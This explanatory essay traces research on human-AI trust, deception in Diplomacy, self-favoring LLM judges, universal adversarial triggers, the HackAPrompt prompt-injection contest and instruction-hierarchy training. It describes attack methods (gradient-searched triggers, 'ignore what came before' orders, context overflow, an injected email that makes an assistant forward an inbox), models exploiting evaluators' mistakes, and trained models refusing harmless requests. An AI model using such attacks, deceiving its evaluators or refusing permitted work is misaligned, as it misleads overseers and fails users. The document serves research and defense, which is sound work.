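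Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied how people decide whether to let an AI act unsupervised and whether to accept an answer after seeing it. Boyd-Graber was the senior author. Nine teams totaling 23 experienced trivia players played 24 matches with AI teammates drafted from a pool of 16, which ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

On buzzer questions, the AI could answer on its own unless its team had muted it. Given a clue about a large-headed man with a multi-colored top hat, one AI buzzed with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than ideal, often after the AI had lost points.

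On the follow-up questions, each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations. According to the results table, the teams' own answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers were right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Teams rarely replaced a correct answer with a wrong AI one (1.7%) and somewhat more often failed to adopt a correct AI answer (3.9%).

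AIs misled teams most by agreeing with their mistakes. When one AI repeated a team's mistake and the other had the right answer, the team missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. Confidence scores were little use for settling disagreements, and decisions that relied on them were right only 52.3% of the time. Explanations that cited particular clues in the question helped teams drop wrong answers. Teams also got better with practice at choosing between AIs that disagreed.

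These players were much harder to mislead than the crowd workers in the fact-checking study, perhaps because they were experts or because they had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. The researchers observed the teams without varying the explanations or confidence scores, so they couldn't tell which features caused the trust. The question writers had also targeted known weaknesses of AI, which may be easier to learn than the failures people meet elsewhere.

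### Lies in Diplomacy

The misleading answers in all of these studies were mistakes, but Peskoff worked on deliberate deception, using the board game Diplomacy. Seven players control European powers on the eve of the First World War. They negotiate before submitting their moves, and they don't have to keep their promises. No one can easily win without allies, but only one player can win, so alliances tend to end in betrayal.

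In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) had players label the messages they sent as truthful or not, and the messages they received as believable or not. Both labels are needed to distinguish successful lies from lies that nobody believes, and an outside reader can't reliably infer either label from the text. Under a deliberately narrow definition, players counted a message as a lie only if they knew it was false and were trying to deceive the listener.

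In 2022 Meta published Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in English. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league, and the press credited it with skill at negotiation and trickery. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu, Peskoff, Boyd-Graber and colleagues examined whether Cicero won through communication or tactics.

They first ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played one another. In each game, three copies could send messages and the other four could not. Depending on the game, the messages were ordinary English, only statements about moves, or random lines from old games. The best kind of message added about 0.2 supply centers, the territories that decide the game, and the true effect could easily have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. This shows that Cicero didn't need conversation to beat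 copies of itself, though copies of one program may have little to persuade each other about.

The researchers therefore also ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. To detect broken promises, they compared what a player had agreed to do with the player's final orders. To detect persuasion, they recorded each player's intended orders before any talking began, and looked for players who switched to a move someone else had suggested. A program extracted promised moves from the messages but missed some vague ones, so the researchers also asked players to mark lies.

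Cicero won nearly every game, even against top players, but people could reliably tell which player it was, and it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the humans. These results cover one system from 2022 and don't set a limit on what language models can do, but they show that a winning record is poor evidence of skill at deception. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), by much of the same team, presents a method for protecting players by detecting offers that are too good to be true, which skilled players learn to spot but typical players often miss.

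### Feng's move into AI oversight

Feng also worked on the Maryland project on deception in conversation, but did not co-write its 2020 paper. Feng was a postdoc with Chenhao Tan at Chicago, then in New York University's Alignment Research Group with He He and Sam Bowman, who had criticized adversarial tests as benchmarks. He He is a former student of Boyd-Graber, and she wrote a 2020 paper on Quizbowl with him, Feng and others.

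George Mason University (2024) described Feng's work on scalable oversight as "an extension" of earlier work on human-AI collaboration, interpretability and adversarial robustness, in a notice for a talk Feng gave that November after moving to George Washington University. This is unusually direct evidence that a research interest continued, but it doesn't show that any particular Maryland technique did.

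The talk was about the risks of using AI to help people evaluate AI. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines one of these risks. Developers often ask a language model to grade the output of other models because it is cheaper than asking people. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. They then showed each model one of its own summaries and one by another model or a person, and asked which was better and, separately, which it had written.

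GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all tended to prefer their own summaries. GPT-4 could also identify its own with 73.5% accuracy without special training. After further training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified theirs more than 90% of the time. Among the differently trained versions, those that were better at recognizing their own text preferred it more strongly.

A model might favor its own summary because the summary is better. The researchers had no human ratings of quality to rule this out, but they had an indirect argument. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard of quality, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries to the other's would add up to 100%. Rates of 70% for GPT-4 and 50% for GPT-3.5, for example, would add up to 120%. The real totals were also above 100%, so on some articles both models must have preferred their own summaries.

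Whether recognition causes the preference is less certain. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the author labels on the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labeled as their own, but only on one of the two sets of articles. Llama 2 showed no clear change on either. The researchers call their evidence initial and cite earlier studies on other tasks in which GPT-4 was worse than GPT-3.5 at recognizing its own text and favored it less.

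*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) addresses the question of quality by using tasks with checkable answers, such as short programs, where a judge model that prefers its own wrong answer is making an error. On one programming benchmark, the average rate of this harmful preference ranged from 39.6% to 67.6% across eleven judge models. Rates for particular pairs of models ranged from 16.7% to 90%, so a judge's reliability depends heavily on which model's work it is comparing with its own.

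Feng has since concentrated on models that mislead the people who supervise them. George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026) reports Feng's two-year project with Kianté Brantley of Harvard. Coefficient Giving awarded $820,000 to Feng's laboratory and $680,000 to Brantley for the work. In the announcement, Feng says that models trained with RLHF can learn to exploit their evaluators' systematic mistakes and produce answers that look correct but aren't. Feng calls this behavior strategic, but a model could also learn it without planning if training rewards whatever evaluators approve. The project will develop public tests for such deception and ways for people to detect it.

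## How did trigger phrases and prompt hacking enter AI safety work?

Feng, Wallace and others had used input reduction, deleting words to see how little of a question a model needed. A year later, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched instead for words to add. They found short strings that push a model towards a chosen output whatever input they are added to. Anyone can copy and reuse a universal trigger, whereas quizbowl writers had to find a new trick for every question.

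### Universal triggers and AutoPrompt

Suppose an attacker wants a program to label every film review negative. The attacker looks for the trigger **t**_adv that makes the following average as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{t}\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(\mathbf{t}_{adv};\mathbf{t}))\big]$$

Here **t** is a review from the collection 𝒯, f is the model's output when the trigger comes before the review, and ỹ is the output the attacker wants ("negative"). The loss, ℒ, is low when the model gives that output a high probability.

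A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word triggers, which is too many to try. The program instead uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if one word of the trigger were replaced with another, so it can concentrate on the most promising swaps. It averages the gradients over a batch of reviews, which favors words that work on many of them. The estimate comes from HotFlip, a method that Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018. The idea of using one attack for all inputs came from image recognition.

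Placing three unrelated words before positive film reviews cut one model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. In natural language inference, adding a single word cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on statements that did follow from the passage. On SQuAD, a trigger in the passage made a reading model answer nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions with an answer the researchers had chosen in advance. They also attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that continues whatever text it receives, and 63 of 100 samples generated after the trigger contained an explicitly racist statement.

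The search needs access to a model's internals, but the resulting trigger often works on other models too. The GPT-2 trigger produced explicitly racist text 58% of the time in a version of GPT-2 three times larger.

Some of the triggers also showed what the models relied on. In the inference data, some words appear mostly in statements with one label, and most of the triggers were such words. The reading models seem to have relied on answer type. When the researchers cut each question down to its first word, such as "who" or "when", the triggers succeeded at least 96% of the time. That test closely resembles input reduction, but Wallace and colleagues credit the idea to a 2018 paper by Saku Sugawara and colleagues. Wallace's team had no such explanation for the GPT-2 trigger, which was nonsense.

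*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, including Wallace, 2020) used a variant of the same search for a harmless purpose. To find out what a language model had learned before anyone trained it for a task, the researchers turned tasks into sentences with a blank to fill. Results depend heavily on the wording of such sentences, so the program searched for added words that made the correct answer more likely. On film reviews, the model RoBERTa was right 91.4% of the time with the program's wording, which was gibberish to a human reader, and 85.2% of the time with wording the researchers wrote.

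Later research on automated jailbreaks used this kind of gradient-guided search to make chatbots break their safety rules. Wallace also recommended the triggers paper in two comments on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

### HackAPrompt

By 2022 people were finding that they could redirect a language model just by typing to it. Remoteli.io ran a Twitter bot that replied cheerfully to posts about remote work. Users then put instructions in their posts, and the bot followed them. This is prompt injection, in which a user's text overrides the developer's instructions. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do or say things it isn't supposed to. According to Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 2.0* (2025), Schulhoff first learned of prompt injection from Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, so this idea did not come from Boyd-Graber's group.

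Schulhoff organized HackAPrompt, a contest that offered $37,500 in prizes and drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries. In *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, with Boyd-Graber as the last author, argue that earlier studies were too small to show which attacks work. One of those studies had collected 78 jailbreak prompts from the internet.

Each of the ten levels gave a model an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence or suggesting a film title, and left a gap for the contestant's text. The contestant had to make the model print a fixed, harmless phrase or reveal a hidden key. A computer could check either result, and nobody had to produce dangerous material. Harder levels blocked certain words or altered the text before the model received it. Contestants could attack GPT-3, ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) or FlanT5-XXL.

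A successful prompt's score was its level's difficulty, from 1 to 10, multiplied by the difference between a fixed number and the prompt's length in tokens (the fragments of text that models read). Success against ChatGPT doubled the score. In the paper's worked example, a 500-token prompt that beats ChatGPT at difficulty 3 earns 2 × 3 × (10,000 − 500) = 57,000 points. The paper's general formula uses 100,000 instead of 10,000, which would give 597,000 points and make brevity matter much less.

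Contestants solved nine levels within a few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis and may have no solution.

The contest produced more than 600,000 prompts. Of the 560,161 that people tried in a practice area, 7.7% worked. Of the 41,596 in formal submissions, 83.2% worked, mainly because people submitted prompts that had already succeeded. As with the Quizbowl questions, neither figure measures how often models fail in ordinary use. The figures also can't be used to rank the models, because contestants chose which model to attack at which level. In practice, 7% or 8% of prompts worked on each of the three models, although the organizers had found ChatGPT harder to attack in their own trials.

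The contest does establish that the failures exist and are varied. Schulhoff and colleagues list 29 techniques and describe how they combine. Some attacks are simply orders, and others also tell the model to ignore what came before. Contestants also disguised forbidden words with typos, or supplied invented examples for the model to imitate. One new technique, context overflow, exploited the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. The researchers had GPT-4 sort 1,000 prompts into these categories, but its labels matched theirs only about 75% of the time, so their counts of each type are approximate.

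They conclude that "prompt based defenses *do not* work", meaning that a developer can't protect a model just by wording its instructions carefully. The contest is good evidence of this for the three 2023 models, although at least 6,000 of the prompts worked on them only some of the time. It is weaker evidence about later models. The paper won the Best Theme Paper award at EMNLP 2023, a leading conference on language processing, according to Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0*.

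### The data and the second contest

At least one group has used the prompts to build a defense. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) describes detectors trained on the practice data. The researchers first replaced the contest's target phrase with random strings, presumably so that a detector couldn't just learn to look for the phrase. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) only compares its own data with HackAPrompt's. In the SaTML contest, some teams built defenses and others attacked them, over 137,063 chats. The paper notes that HackAPrompt's defenses were just prompts and simple rules, while SaTML's included more complex filters.

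Learn Prompting, which Schulhoff founded, announced a second HackAPrompt in January 2025 with $100,000 in prizes, though its page on the first contest lists the second one's prizes as $500,000. It planned to extend the attacks from chatbots to AI agents that use tools, and to more speculative threats such as malware that uses a language model to rewrite itself. Far fewer results are public from the second contest than from the first. On the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, the organizers' page, *hackaprompt*, lists 602,000 rows from 2023 and one later set of 16,900 rows, last updated in July 2025.

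Schulhoff also led *The Prompt Report*, a survey of more than 1,500 papers on prompting. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Schulhoff wrote with Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and others, reports that attackers can get past existing defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting to them.

Other organizers have continued to run similar contests. The security company Gray Swan relaunched its own in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes an earlier competition whose organizers gave the full data to the British and American governments' AI testing bodies.

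### The instruction hierarchy

Training might protect a model when careful wording doesn't. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) attribute prompt injection and related attacks to language models giving a stranger's text the same authority as their developer's. In their example, a user asks an email assistant to read the latest message, which contains an order to forward the whole inbox to someone else, and the assistant does so. They compare this to a computer on which every program has full control. Operating systems solved that problem decades ago by giving programs different privileges.

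They rank the system message, in which the developer describes the model's job, above the user's messages, and the results of tools such as web searches at the bottom. But a model shouldn't ignore every lower-ranked instruction. If the developer has set up a car sales assistant and the user asks it to speak Spanish, it should. If the user orders it to sell a car for a dollar, it should ignore the order, or refuse if it can't ignore it.

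The researchers made training examples for each case:

- For compatible instructions, they took a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" and split it into parts. They placed the parts at different levels of the ranking and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request.
- For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. A model whose job is to translate, for example, should translate an order hidden in the text instead of obeying it.

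They trained a second language model to write injections, which put conflicting instructions into web searches, and rewarded it when it confused the first model. They left jailbreaks out of the training data to test whether the training would generalize to them.

They applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared the result with a version trained similarly but without hierarchy examples. Robustness rose on every main test, by up to 63%, and scores on general ability stayed about the same. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%. The ranking may not fully explain this gain because, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers put the jailbreaks in the system message, which ranks highest.

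In line with HackAPrompt's conclusion, writing the ranking out in the system message protected the model far less than training did.

The training also caused some needless refusals. The trained model followed harmless instructions almost as well as before on most tests, but did worse on two. One test used innocent questions about the system message, and the other used permitted requests wrapped in text that looked like a jailbreak. Wallace and colleagues had designed both to be difficult and expected little effect in normal use. They also thought the model was probably still vulnerable to strong attacks.

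Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, who had trained models to ignore all instructions in the user's text. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore gives Wallace and colleagues too much credit when it calls their work the first response to the problem that used training. They added several levels of trust and tried to keep models obeying harmless requests.

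### IH-Challenge

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI paper, explicitly credit the hierarchy to Wallace and colleagues and give it a formal definition. The ranking now has four levels: system, developer, user and tool. Let R₀ be all possible responses, Sₖ the responses that would satisfy the k-th source, counting from the top, and Rₖ the responses still acceptable after that source. Then

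$$R_k = R_{k-1} \cap S_k \ \text{ if any response is left; if not, } \ R_k = R_{k-1}$$

Each source of instructions narrows the set of acceptable responses, unless that would leave none. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for a reply in Spanish, a response can satisfy both. If the user asks for the PIN, no response can, and the model should disregard the request.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes several pitfalls in training a model to do this. A model may fail because a task is too complicated rather than because it obeyed the wrong source, a second model acting as judge can make mistakes, and a model can score well by refusing everything. Guo and colleagues therefore used very simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as always including the word "kiwi". They also added tasks in which a request looks forbidden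 but isn't, such as asking for a password that the system message describes as not confidential.

An attacking model wrote a lower-ranked message, tried it on the model in training, and revised it after seeing the result. The Quizbowl writers had worked in much the same way, though Guo and colleagues don't cite them.

After the researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks, its average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When the system message included a safety policy, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Leaving out the tasks that discourage needless refusal raised the model's robustness slightly more, to 95.7%, but lowered its average helpfulness score on the safety tests from 0.773 to 0.613.

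They also paid 127 people to attack the models, and successful attackers shared a bounty. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one. Having a second copy of the retrained model check the answers lowered this to 7.1%. These figures are more informative than results from the fixed tests because the attackers could adjust to the model. When the researchers trained another model to attack the retrained one, the attacking model's success rate climbed steadily.

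In OpenAI's announcement, the model's science and mathematics scores held up, but its chat win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score for users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The announcement's heading for these results, "No capability regressions", therefore isn't quite right. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests by July 2026, and the company had trained a model to find new attacks.

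### Maryland's share of the work

HackAPrompt has the closest ties to Maryland. Schulhoff, Boyd-Graber and one other author gave the university as their affiliation, Si had recently left for Stanford, and the authors thank Peskoff and Daumé for advice. In a 2022 study, Deep Ganguli and colleagues had people attack language models. Schulhoff and his coauthors describe that study as building on the Quizbowl paper *Trick Me If You Can* and a similar 2020 project, though Ganguli's team might describe its origins differently.

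Feng was the triggers paper's only author at Maryland. Wallace and Matt Gardner were at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and Sameer Singh was at the University of California, Irvine. The paper cites both *Trick Me If You Can* and the input reduction paper, but only as examples of related work, and its search method came from HotFlip. Wallace had moved to Berkeley by the time of *AutoPrompt*, whose other authors were all at Irvine. Wallace did a doctorate at Berkeley with Dan Klein and Dawn Song, according to a University of Pennsylvania talk notice (2026). Wallace and Feng worked together again on a paper about hidden attacks on training data, which is listed in IIT Gandhinagar's *Eric Wallace*.

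Six researchers at OpenAI wrote *The Instruction Hierarchy*, whose main idea comes from computer security. The paper cites HackAPrompt when describing the attacks, but tests the model on data from two other prompt hacking games, Tensor Trust and Gandalf. It cites the triggers paper as an example of automated attack, alongside a 2023 jailbreak method by Andy Zou and colleagues. Maryland's clearest contribution to the defense is therefore Wallace, who learned to attack language models there before going to Berkeley and OpenAI. Nikhil Kandpal, who co-wrote the triggers paper, also co-wrote *IH-Challenge*, which thanks Wallace for feedback.
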